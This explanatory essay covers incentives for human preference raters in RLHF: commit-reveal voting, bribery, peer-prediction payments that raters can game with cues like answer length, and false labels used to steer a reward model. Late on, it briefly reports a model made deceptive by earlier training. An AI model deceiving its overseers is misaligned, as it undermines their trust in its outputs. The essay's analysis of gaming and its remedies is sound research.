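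1. Alice decides to vote for B and generates a long random number, called a salt, which she keeps secret.
2. She computes the hash of her vote together with the salt, and posts the hash.
3. The other voters do the same until voting closes.
4. Alice posts her vote and her salt.
5. The program hashes them again and counts the vote if the result matches the string she posted earlier.

Alice can't change her vote between steps 2 and 4. To pass it off as a vote for A, she would need to find a salt that, combined with A, gives the same hash, which is practically impossible with a good hash function.

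The salt keeps the vote secret. Suppose Alice hashed only the letter B. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the letter A always gives a string that begins 559aead0, and B gives one that begins df7e70e5. Anyone could hash both letters, compare the results with Alice's string and learn her vote. A short salt would barely slow them down, since a four-digit number leaves only 20,000 combinations of vote and salt to try. With a random 256-bit salt, there are far too many combinations for any computer to test.

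Alice also needs a new salt for every vote, because once she has revealed a salt, anybody can combine it with A and with B to check whether she has used it again.

A lazy voter can still copy Alice's vote without knowing what it is. Bob posts the same hash as Alice, waits for her to reveal, and then posts the same vote and salt. The usual remedy is to have each voter include their identity and the case number in the text they hash. Bob's copied string would then fail the check in step 5, because it contains Alice's name instead of his.

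The fourth step creates a problem that ordinary blinding doesn't have, because each voter must come back to reveal her vote. Only Alice knows her salt, so if she forgets to reveal it, nobody else can open her vote. According to George, Kleros doesn't count such a vote and penalises the juror as if she had not voted. For this reason, Kleros lets each court turn commit-reveal on or off. If each rater on a three-person panel forgot 5% of the time, about 14% of comparisons would be missing at least one vote. George suggests an app that stores the salt and reveals it automatically, although this would fail if the voter's device were switched off.

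Some voters might choose not to reveal their votes. Whoever reveals last can first see all the other revealed votes. If the penalty for losing is higher than the penalty for not revealing, a voter on the losing side does better by not revealing, and the published result then looks more lopsided than the real vote. The penalty for not revealing must therefore be at least as high as the penalty for losing. UMA's rules penalize missed and wrong votes equally.

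### Bribery and collusion

UMA claims that sealed votes prevent bribery because an attacker cannot confirm how a bribed voter voted. That is true only if the voter keeps their vote and salt secret. A voter who wants the money can privately send both to the briber before voting closes. The briber can then hash them together and confirm the vote by finding the matching hash on the public record.

A court could try to deter this by penalising any juror whose salt someone else submits before the reveal. A juror who handed over the salt would then risk the briber submitting it. But George points out that the juror could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the briber that the sealed vote was for B without disclosing the salt. He describes efforts to stop jurors from proving their votes as something of a cat-and-mouse game.

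A briber may only need to wait for the reveal. UMA acknowledges that everybody can see the votes once voters have revealed them, so a briber can promise to pay voters who prove they voted as asked. A program on the blockchain can make that promise credible by holding the money and releasing it automatically. A polling booth gives stronger protection than commit-reveal, which leaves every voter with proof of their vote. Voters leave a booth without any record of their choice, so they can take the bribe and vote as they please.

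Raters can collude without seeing each other's votes. A group can agree beforehand to always choose the longer answer, and any member who wants proof that the others complied can ask for their salts. Sealed votes also make some deception easier. George imagines a juror with a large holding of tokens who publicly argues for "No", hoping that others will follow, while planning to vote "Yes" and collect part of their lost deposits. If votes are visible, the others can check how that juror voted before casting their own.

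Hiding the running total still makes an attack harder to plan. Suppose 90 of 101 votes are in and the honest answer leads by 48 to 42. An attacker who can see this knows that nine of the remaining eleven votes would be enough, and can decide whether they are worth the price. Without the total, the attacker has to buy extra votes to be safe or risk buying too few. UMA cites a 2024 case in which a large holder and allies bought tokens to push through a $24 million proposal at Compound, a lending system. UMA argues that they could see from the tallies exactly how many tokens they needed. George argues more modestly that sealed votes reduce how much information about votes gets around, because most jurors are probably not malicious and won't reveal early.

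UMA also cites its own figure that 98.2% of outcomes went undisputed as evidence that its voting system works. But those outcomes never went to a sealed vote, so only the remaining thousand or so could show how well sealed voting performs. UMA describes three such votes on Polymarket questions. Voters were nearly unanimous in each, but agreement alone doesn't show that they were right.

UMA argues that if voters act on independent, slightly noisy information, the law of large numbers will bring the vote close to the truth. But it also counts it as a strength that voters consult the same trusted data sources, which makes their errors less independent.

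### Looking for copied votes at Kleros

Kleros's early *Doges on Trial* pilot provides a rare test of whether voters copy each other when they can. Jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog from a popular internet meme. Each vote was visible on the blockchain as soon as the juror cast it, so later voters could look up the earlier votes.

Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* uses the order of votes to check whether jurors copied earlier votes. In a 2–1 decision where three different people voted in random order, the losing vote should come last a third of the time. If late voters check the earlier votes and join the winning side, it should come last less often. After excluding cases in which someone was trying to bribe jurors, Kleros had 26 rounds with a split vote, 16 with three votes and ten with seven. These contained 35 losing votes, of which 11 came after the winning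 side had a majority. Kleros calculated that random order would have produced 13.25 on average, after allowing for jurors who held several votes and cast them together.

Copying would produce a difference in this direction, but the p-value is 0.32, so a count this low would not be surprising even if nobody had copied. Kleros rightly says only that it found no convincing evidence of copying.

With so few rounds, the test would have missed a good deal of copying. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the count would have had to fall from 13 to about seven for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If copying had prevented a quarter of the late losing votes, a test of this size would have missed the effect about three times out of four.

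Leaving out unanimous rounds makes copying harder to find. If a third juror sees two matching votes and copies them, the result is 3–0 and drops out of the data. Most cases in the pilot were unanimous, and the test cannot distinguish easy pictures from copied votes. If the second juror copies the first and the third honestly disagrees, Kleros would even take the third juror's late losing vote as a sign of independence.

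Kleros jurors also had less reason to copy earlier votes than raters in a simple cascade, because their payment depended on the outcome after any appeals. A juror who expected a later panel to reverse the early votes stood to gain by disagreeing with them. Raters paid only for matching the current majority would be more tempted to copy.

### Independent labelling and successive review

Labelling projects sometimes have one person check another's work instead of collecting separate judgements. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024) compared the two methods on aerial photographs of the Negev desert, where 24 students had to find and outline small solar panels. Half the students worked independently in teams of three, and the final label contained whatever at least two of them had marked. In the other teams, the first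 student marked the image, the second corrected the first student's work, and the third corrected the result.

The independent teams made fewer false markings. Their precision (the share of their markings that were really solar panels) was 0.03 higher when they looked for panels and 0.12 higher when they traced the outlines. The two methods did not differ significantly on F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of real panels that a team marked). According to the paper, successive review missed less of the panels' area, but the p-value for that difference is 0.08.

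The reviewers may have been too reluctant to delete what they saw, but the two methods also used different aggregation rules. An independent team needed two votes out of three to include a marking, whereas a false marking in a reviewed image stayed unless a later student removed it. The voting rule would reduce false markings even if all the students had been equally willing to disagree. To isolate the effect of seeing earlier work, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw previous markings but still voted by majority. The study also had only four teams for each method.

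The results concern objects that are either present or absent, so they are weak evidence of how a preference rater would react to someone else's choice. The same design would be easy to try with preference labels, for example by showing half the raters a previous label, sometimes a deliberately wrong one, and counting how often they change it.

### What raters still share when votes are hidden

If votes are hidden, raters can't influence one another through them, but a cue that every rater sees can still mislead them all. Hiding votes therefore cannot lower the error floor described earlier.

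The two kinds of dependence interact in the earlier example, where raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 40% of the time on the fifth of comparisons with a misleading cue. If 25 raters vote without seeing each other's votes, the majority is right on 83.0% of all comparisons. If they vote in turn and respond to earlier votes as in a cascade, the majority is right on 75.9%.

All of the improvement comes from the ordinary comparisons, where hiding votes raises accuracy from 85.7% to over 99.9%. On the misleading comparisons, hiding votes lowers accuracy from 36.8% to 15.4%. Visible votes do better there because the first two raters sometimes both resist the misleading cue by chance, and everyone else follows them to the right answer. With hidden votes, each rater responds to the cue independently, and the majority usually follows it.

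People who revise their answers after seeing a whole group's can strengthen a bias they share. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a biased crowd move towards the more common answers, so that their estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Whether influence strengthens a shared bias or, occasionally, breaks it depends on who votes first and what the others see.

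Hidden votes also preserve disagreement among raters on misleading comparisons. In the example, 25 hidden votes would split about 15 to 10 in favour of the wrong answer, while visible votes would end 25–0 on 76% of these comparisons. The developer can use a close split as a warning that the comparison may be worth checking. If a stronger cue swayed 95% of raters, hidden votes would be nearly unanimous too, and the developer would lose that warning.

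## Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Hiding votes stops raters from copying each other, but they can still choose without reading. If every comparison earns the same fee, the fastest rater earns the most. To reward careful work instead, a developer needs something to check the labels against. Most comparisons have no verified answer, and asking an expert to judge them all would make the raters unnecessary. The remaining option is to check each rater's labels against those of other raters. Two people who read the same responses carefully should agree more often than two people who guess, so a developer can pay each rater according to how well their labels match a colleague's.

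Researchers call these payment rules peer prediction and developed most of them for tasks such as peer grading and online reviews, though recent papers name RLHF as a possible use. A developer can also create the same incentive by accident if raters know that people who often disagree with the rest lose work.

### Simple agreement payment

The simplest rule picks a colleague j at random and pays rater i

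match(r_i, r_j),

where r_i and r_j are their labels on the same comparison, and match is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ.

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), this rule rewards honesty provided that a rater who has reached a judgement thinks a colleague is more likely to have reached that judgement than any other one.

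That condition can easily fail. Suppose each comparison sets a new model against an old one. Raters can tell them apart by style, and everyone knows that the new model gives the better answer 90% of the time. Each rater judges correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If a rater finds the old model's answer better, the chance that a colleague judged the pair the same way is only 38%, so the rater earns more by choosing the new model. If everyone reasons like this, every label favours the new model, and the developer never finds out where the old one was better.

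### Subtracting chance agreement

Raters who always choose the new model match every time, whereas honest raters match 58% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction in 2013, which Shnayder and colleagues later extended to more than two options. It subtracts matches between unrelated comparisons. If both raters judged comparison x, and rater j also judged an unrelated comparison y, rater i receives

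match(r_i(x), r_j(x)) − match(r_i(x), r_j(y)).

Averaged over many comparisons, the second term is the agreement expected by chance, as in Cohen's kappa. Raters who always choose the new model also match on unrelated comparisons, so they earn zero. Honest raters, who choose the new model 66% of the time and would match by chance 55% of the time, earn about 0.03 per comparison.

The correction also helps the rater who prefers the old model's answer. Colleagues choose the old model on 34% of all comparisons, but on 38% of those where this rater prefers it. An honest label therefore earns 0.04 on average, while choosing the new model instead loses 0.04.

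The argument assumes that the comparisons are statistically alike before anyone reads them, and that raters treat them all the same way. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) points out that comparisons between several answers to one prompt are not statistically alike, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is probably better than C.

Their payment uses this pattern. Rater i compares A with B, rater j compares C with B, and rater k compares C with A. Each choice s is +1 for the first answer named and −1 for the second, and rater i receives

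s_i × s_j − s_i × s_k.

A rater who prefers A to B should expect C to do better against B than against A, so the rule rewards matching j and penalises matching k. The proof requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Under this condition, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change strategy. It also pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy.

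### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed asking people for a prediction as well as an answer. Under his Bayesian truth serum, raters would choose an answer and estimate what share of their colleagues will choose each one. His original proof needs an infinite number of participants, but later versions work with small groups. The version by Radanovic and Faltings pays rater i

match(r_i, r_j) / b_j(r_i) + R(b_i, r_j),

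where b_j(r_i) is the share of raters that colleague j expected to choose rater i's label. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* explains the two parts. The first, called the information score, pays more for a match on a label that the colleague expected to be rare. The second, the prediction score, pays for an accurate forecast. One suitable forecasting rule is R(b, s) = 2b(s) − Σ b(x)², summed over the possible labels x, which gives the highest average score to people who state their true expectations.

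In the earlier example, the rater who preferred the old model's answer has a 38% chance of matching a colleague by labeling honestly. A colleague who also preferred the old model would have predicted 38% support for it, so the average information score is 0.38/0.38, or 1. Choosing the new model would produce a match 62% of the time, but a colleague who preferred the new model would have predicted 68% support for it, so the average score would be only 0.62/0.68, or about 0.91.

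The two 38% figures cancel because both raters start from the same beliefs about how often each model wins and how often raters misread. Economists call this a common prior. The payment also works only if preferring an answer raises the support a rater expects for it.

Collusion is a further problem. Kleros describes someone with two votes on a case where honest voters would split 67 to 33. The person casts both votes for the less popular option and predicts only 10% support for it each time. If the system pairs the two votes, each earns an information score of 10, compared with about 3 for a match on honest predictions. A rater with two accounts could do the same.

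### When raters can all see which answer is longer

Suppose two raters judge answers A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each rater correctly identifies the better answer with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. Both raters can also see which answer is longer. A and B are equally likely to be longer, and length is unrelated to quality.

If both raters report honestly, they match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If both choose the longer answer, they always match. Either way, each rater chooses A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5.

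| Payment rule | Both report honestly | Both choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Agreement minus chance | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 1.51 | 2.00 |

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for giving the same label every time. But raters who judge by length choose A on some comparisons and B on others, just as honest raters do, so the correction removes only half of their reward. The truth serum doesn't help either, because raters who all judge by length can predict one another perfectly. The payment in *Carrot and Stick* has the same weakness, because ranking answers by length also gives transitive preferences. With three answers of random quality and length, honest raters who judge each pair with 70% accuracy would earn about 0.11, while raters who judge by length would earn 0.67.

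More accurate raters would narrow the gap, but only raters who never make a mistake would close it. After the subtraction, honest raters with accuracy p earn (2p − 1)²/2, which is 0.32 at 90% accuracy and 0.5 at 100%.

Honest reporting is still an equilibrium. If everyone else reads carefully, a rater who always picks the longer answer matches them half the time and earns nothing after the subtraction, while one who reads earns 0.08. But once more than about 14% of colleagues always pick the longer answer, doing so pays better than reading, even if reading takes no effort. If longer answers are better 70% of the time, picking them pays as well as reading even when every colleague is honest.

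### Cheap shared signals and possible remedies

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that the problem is general. Its main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can notice an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, but judging its argument takes work.

They consider every payment rule that uses only the participants' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how their judgements are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which everybody would be better off reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe than reporting honestly. In their proof, this signal has exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgement, so participants are paid the same for reporting either one, but careful participants put in more effort.

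The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that raters will always end up in them. A real cue is also unlikely to be as clear to everyone as length is in the example. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction as mixed. People reported truthfully in several studies but colluded on uninformative answers in another. None of those experiments used preference labels.

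Their own remedy is to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator's and pay a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that this never needs more checks than a scheme that also uses any of the peer prediction rules they examined.

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), Kong and Schoenebeck suggested another method, which asks people for their own judgement and for a prediction of what less careful or less expert people would say. The payment can favour careful raters because someone who has read both answers can guess that a hurried colleague will choose the longer one, while the hurried colleague cannot guess what a careful reading would find. The method depends on experts knowing what non-experts believe, but careful raters may not realise how much a cue sways other people.

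A developer could also stop paying raters for agreement that a known cue explains. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) does this for written reviews. It uses a language model to estimate how well one review predicts another after accounting for "shortcut" information, such as writing style or anything in a summary of the reviewed work.

In the length example, the developer could pair each comparison in which A is longer with an unrelated one in which A is also longer. Raters who follow length would then match on both and earn nothing, while honest raters would still earn 0.08. This works only if the developer knows about the cue beforehand. If raters all followed a confident tone instead, they would earn 0.5.

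### Bonuses, shuffled answers and different beliefs

The proofs so far concern average payments, but raters may care about more than the average. A contractor might pay a bonus only above a certain score, for example, or rehire only the top scorers. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If colleagues report honestly, then for every threshold t,

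P(score from honesty ≥ t) ≥ P(score from any other strategy ≥ t).

Honesty is then the best choice for anybody who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever the bonus scheme.

A payment rule called the peer truth serum can fail this test. It pays 1/R(s) for a match on label s, where R(s) is how common that label is overall. In the example of the new and old models, a match on the old model pays 2.94 and a match on the new one pays 1.52. Honest raters average 1.06 per comparison, while a rater who always chooses the old model averages 1. But on any one comparison, that rater has a 34% chance of the higher payment, compared with 13% for an honest rater. If only the higher payment counts towards a bonus, raters do better by always choosing the old model than by answering honestly.

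One solution is to use the score to set a rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. If scores range from S_min to S_max, a rater with score S wins with probability (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min). Raising the average score is then the same as raising the chance of winning. But luck plays a larger part, so payments reflect a rater's care less reliably.

For labels with two options, Zhang and colleagues suggest fixing in advance the share of each label in every rater's answers. If the target is half A and half B, and a rater chooses A on 60 comparisons out of 100, the system randomly changes ten of those to B before counting matches. Raters then gain nothing by choosing the more common label more often. In most of their two-option simulations, this method responded to effort more reliably than the other methods that met the stricter standard.

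For rankings, simple agreement may be enough. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pays raters by the number of pairs of answers that they and another rater put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders. With only two answers, this is the simple agreement payment with a penalty of 1 for a mismatch. The rule meets the stricter standard if no answer looks likelier to be good before anyone reads it, and if raters are more likely to put two answers in the right order than the wrong one. The example of the new and old models fails the first condition, so developers have a reason to hide which model wrote each answer. In tests on real rankings of sushi, honest reports generally earned more than random ones, but not at every threshold.

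Raters could still coordinate by always choosing the first answer. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each rater. Shuffling wouldn't stop raters from always choosing the longer answer, because it is longer in either position. Rephrasing might help if it made each answer long for some raters and short for others, but the raters would then be judging different texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude signals that take little effort to observe, and that the payment would work less well where such signals exist.

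Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, address the assumption of a common prior. In their method, participants answer a question, and separate "experts" estimate how likely each answer is before and after seeing another participant's answer. For each expert and each other participant t, participant s scores

log P(t's answer, given s's answer) − log P(t's answer).

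An informative answer should make other raters' answers easier to predict. If all raters have the same prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium that pays them at least as much as any other. The paper's new theorem does not assume a common prior, but requires a large and "diverse" pool of raters instead.

"Diverse" here means only that the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from the same population of priors, and that there is a limit on how far any two of them can differ. Recruiting from many countries would not meet these conditions if the participants and experts came from different populations, but a pool whose members all favour long answers could meet them.

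The guarantee is also weaker. With high probability, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by being the only one to stop answering honestly. The theorem does not show that honesty pays better than other equilibria, so participants might still earn more if they all judged by length. The guarantee can also require a large pool, about 1,300 participants and as many experts for a question with two possible answers, if both of the theorem's limits on variation are 1, ε is 0.1 and the guarantee must hold with 95% probability. Smaller pools might work, but the proof does not cover them.

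All the participants and experts in the paper's experiments were language models, so the experiments cannot show whether paid human raters would read more carefully under such a scheme. In one experiment, the researchers used the scores to train a model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

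### Jurors who expect others to get it wrong

Kleros pays its jurors for agreeing with the final outcome, so its *Doges on Trial* pilot gives some idea of how people behave when money depends on agreement. The jurors faced a problem similar to that of preference raters.

"Doge" can mean a ruler of the old Venetian republic as well as the dog in the internet meme, and someone submitted a portrait of one such ruler, Leonardo Loredan. Kleros points out that a juror who knew the older meaning might think the portrait counted, expect the other jurors not to know it, and vote "not doge" to avoid losing money.

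A preference rater may face the same choice. Suppose 40% of raters notice dangerous advice in the longer of two answers, and the other 60% choose that answer for its length. A rater who noticed the danger and expects this split has a 40% chance of matching a colleague by voting honestly and a 60% chance by choosing the longer answer. If all the raters who noticed the danger switch, the 60–40 split becomes unanimous. The majority is wrong either way, but the developer loses the warning that a close vote would have given. Subtracting chance agreement does not change the incentive, because the expected payment is then −0.1 for an honest vote and +0.1 for choosing the longer answer.

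Better evidence may help if everyone sees it. The person who submitted Loredan's portrait added explanatory text to the picture, and Kleros concluded that such evidence helps jurors converge on an informed answer. A similar picture of an earlier doge, Paolo Lucio Anafesto, had a more mixed result, perhaps because historians are not sure that he existed. Two pictures are weak support, but the idea makes sense for labelling. If all raters see a note about the dangerous advice, the careful ones have less reason to hide what they noticed.

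### Always choosing the common answer

About 70% of the votes in the pilot were for "not doge", so a juror might have tried to save effort by always voting that way. Kleros estimated that one extra juror doing this would have lost 48.9 more deposits than they gained, assuming the outcomes stayed the same. Most decisions were unanimous, so a juror who agreed with the others had no lost deposits to share. When the vote was split, the juror could lose a whole deposit but would usually gain only a share of one. The estimate leaves out the fees that jurors earn.

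Fees can make this strategy attractive when one answer is very common. If the common answer wins with probability t and each correct vote earns a fee f, always choosing it loses money only if the penalty for a wrong vote is greater than

f × t / (1 − t).

The penalty has to be about 5.7 times the fee at t = 0.85 and 19 times the fee at t = 0.95. In the Kleros court that decides who belongs on a list of verified humans, "reject" wins about 85% of the time, and Kleros says deposits there have become rather large. An honest juror could therefore lose the earnings from many cases through one mistake.

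Kleros has considered reducing the penalty when other jurors expected some support for the losing answer. In its worked example, a lazy juror's average penalty is three times an honest juror's under the existing rule and 3.9 times under the proposed one. Neither rule would do much to deter raters from following a cue that usually matches the majority answer, since they would seldom pay the penalty.

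### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker can also exploit payment for agreement. In the p+epsilon attack, which Vitalik Buterin described, the attacker promises to pay p + ε to jurors who vote for the attacker's side, but only if that side loses. Here p is the normal reward for voting with the winning side, and ε is a small extra sum.

| Juror's vote | Honest side wins | Attacker's side wins |
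|---|---|---|
| For the honest side | p | 0 |
| For the attacker's side | p + ε | p |

Whichever side wins, a juror earns more by voting for the attacker's side. If all the jurors reason this way, the attacker wins and owes nothing. Kleros's actual payments are more complicated, because they also depend on how many jurors are on the losing side and on the result of any appeal.

Attackers tried this kind of bribery during the pilot, using programs on the blockchain that guaranteed payment. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, only 33 of the 163 votes cast under a guaranteed bribe went to the attacker's side. The attacker's side won two rounds of one dispute but lost the next 14–0, when no bribe was offered.

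Jurors seem to have cared about more than the payments in the table. Kleros suggests that many wanted the project to succeed, that some may not have understood the offer or trusted the attacker's program, and that several found the bribe too small. A larger bribe or a less committed group might produce a different result. The 163 votes are weaker evidence than 163 independent decisions would be, because they came from a small pool of people who mostly either always accepted or always refused.

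### Judging or guessing

Lawyers disagree about whether jurors who are paid for agreeing with one another are judging. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel argue in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that they are not. Arbitrators ask which outcome the evidence and rules best support, whereas Kleros and UMA voters are paid to predict what other voters will choose.

These systems rely on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it without communicating. Their designers expect the fair or correct answer to stand out. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel reply that disputes usually arise because no answer is obvious, and that a shared prejudice or misconception can stand out just as well. They call such an answer a "phony focal point", which can be stable even if it is wrong.

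Abeer Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, answered an earlier critic in *Kleros: Gaming in justice – Kleros response*. He argues that jurors do reason about the case, using the evidence and the court's written policies, and that they can discuss it with one another and appeal a result they think is wrong. He adds that judges and arbitrators also have biases and financial motives, and that critics have offered no sound empirical evidence that Kleros produces unjust decisions. Sharma accepts that crowds judge well only if their members are diverse and think independently, but the group chats he cites as evidence of deliberation could make jurors less independent.

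The pilot offers some support for each side. Most jurors refused a bribe that would have appealed to anyone interested only in the payout. But their decisions on pictures that showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat suggest that they also followed convention. The court's policy required only that a picture contain a doge, and all 11 of these pictures did. The jurors accepted two early ones and rejected the other nine, and most of the later decisions were unanimous. Kleros describes this as a precedent that made later rulings predictable. The jurors may have had a reason, since a separate policy denied a reward to cat pictures that also contained a doge. Even so, they came to agree on an answer that contradicted the first policy's plain wording. Raters paid for agreement could settle on a preference for bulleted lists in the same way.

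Whether raters should guess what others think depends on their role. Raters who stand in for the designers are supposed to predict the designers' judgement, but paying for agreement rewards them for predicting other raters' answers instead. When raters are supplying evidence or speaking for the public, the developer needs their own views, and guessing hides them.

Sharma and the critic he was answering agreed on one useful experiment, which would compare the decisions of jurors paid for agreement with those of ordinary juries. A developer could run a version on comparisons where experts have already found the longer answer worse, paying half its raters for agreement and the other half a flat fee.

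## Raters who misreport to steer the trained model

Some raters may care more about how the model will behave than about their pay. For example, a rater might give false preference labels to make the model take one side in a political argument. A flat fee removes the financial incentive to misreport, but not the incentive to steer the model. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

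### Why an average rewards exaggeration

Suppose five raters say how warm a model's tone should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their ideal scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so honest reports average 4.0. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 6, the average rises to 4.8, closer to that rater's ideal. The rater can do this without knowing the other reports, as long as they expect the average to fall below 6.

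The other raters can exaggerate too. If they all do, the reports can end up at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, where no rater gains by changing their report alone. The average is still 4, but the developer sees a panel split between two extremes, even though the raters' real opinions were fairly close.

The median, or middle score, removes this incentive. It is 4 when everyone is honest and stays at 4 if the last rater reports 10. That rater can move it only by reporting a score below 4, which moves it the wrong way. Reporting 0, for example, would lower it to 3.

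This works if each rater likes the result less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Hervé Moulin studied strategyproof rules for them in 1980. But suppose a rater wants a score of 6 and prefers 3 to 4, perhaps because a half-warm tone sounds insincere. That rater would gain by reporting 0 if it lowered the result from 4 to 3.

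### Why pooling comparisons brings the incentive back

Raters have no reason to lie in a majority vote on a single comparison if they care only about the label on that comparison. If a rater wants answer A to win, a vote for B either changes nothing or makes B win.

A reward model pools many comparisons, so a false label on one comparison can affect the scores of answers in others. Suppose five raters compare three answers to the same prompt, two at a time. Two raters like A best, then B, then C. The other three like B best, then A, then C. The two who favour A can lower B's score by falsely choosing C over B.

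| Labels | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| A's two supporters choose C over B | 7 | 6 | 2 |

When every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, so the false labels put A on top. They don't change the majority on any pair, since B still beats both A and C by three votes to two. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up wins in this way.

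False labels can also affect answers to other prompts. A reward model learns how much raters value features such as length or warmth, then applies this to every prompt. A rater who wants colder answers about politics could therefore make them more likely by choosing colder answers about cooking.

### How one rater can change the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two features, which we can call directness and warmth. One rater values only directness and the other only warmth. The developer must choose between a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on both features, and a blunt style, which scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced style has a total value of 1.0 and the blunt style 0.75, so the developer chooses the balanced one.

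The first rater can raise their real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like directness. The balanced style then seems worthless to this rater, so its total value falls to 0.5, while the blunt style stays at 0.75 and wins.

With preference labels, the rater would express this false preference on pairs of answers that are equally direct. An honest rater who doesn't care about warmth would choose the warmer answer from such a pair half the time. To imitate the false preference when the answers differ in warmth by 1, the misreporting rater would choose the colder one about 73% of the time.

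The method in this example, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's preferences separately and looks for the policy (way of answering) with the highest average value across raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which aims for the policy that is best for the least satisfied rater, so a rater can gain by pretending to be less satisfied than they are. Both methods are meant for raters who disagree, so these proofs do not directly cover the usual practice of fitting one reward model to everyone's labels.

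In the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy nearly all the value of the result. Suppose ten raters mildly prefer accurate answers, while an eleventh wants something found only in a useless answer, which contains a tiny amount of it. The useless answer is also full of emoji, which nobody cares about. By claiming to love emoji, the eleventh rater can outweigh the other ten. This example depends on the honest raters' preferences being weak. Each has only a tenth of the maximum strength the method allows, while the dishonest rater claims the maximum.

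### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule uses no chance, accepts every possible ranking of the options, and can choose among three or more winners, then either one fixed voter always gets their favourite or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible total satisfaction in the worst case. For example, suppose a method always picks the favourite answer of one of five raters. If that answer is worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, while another answer is worth almost 1 to all five, the method achieves a total of about 1 when nearly 5 was possible.

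The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two answers, or to a median when preferences are single-peaked. It also does not show how often raters will manipulate a rule. A rule counts as manipulable if one voter could gain by misreporting in one situation, even if that voter would need to know everyone else's votes to do so.

### A median for reward models and its cost

To escape the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. Their method then has three steps:

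1. Estimate from each rater's labels how much weight that rater gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median of the raters' weights on each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, raters would do best to report honestly. The chosen policy has as much of a feature as possible if the median reported weight on that feature is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight cannot change the sign of the median, and pretending to dislike warmth can only make the model colder.

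Because the developer estimates the weights from noisy labels, raters may still gain a little by misreporting. With d features and n labels from each rater, the limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the labels halves it. The limit also depends on whether each rater's comparisons cover the full range of ways the trained model might behave.

The method also costs something in quality. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bound on how far its policy falls short of the best average satisfaction is

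√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average, and the second reflects errors in estimating the weights. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term, but each rater must then give 16 times as many labels to keep the second from growing. That is demanding, since the average rater in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference gave only about 20 to 30 labels on the published comparisons.

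More raters may not help if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of +1 and 40% give it −4. The average is −1, but the median of a large panel is +1, so the method makes the model as warm as possible even though a cold one would give more satisfaction overall. The paper's proof that the first term shrinks assumes that the median approaches the average as the panel grows, which is reasonable when opinions are symmetric but not here. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be with real raters.

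### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that the usual method of pooling everyone's labels approaches a strategyproof vote if raters' labels are deterministic, meaning that each rater always chooses the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Each choice between two answers is then a separate issue, and the trained model follows the share of votes on each side.

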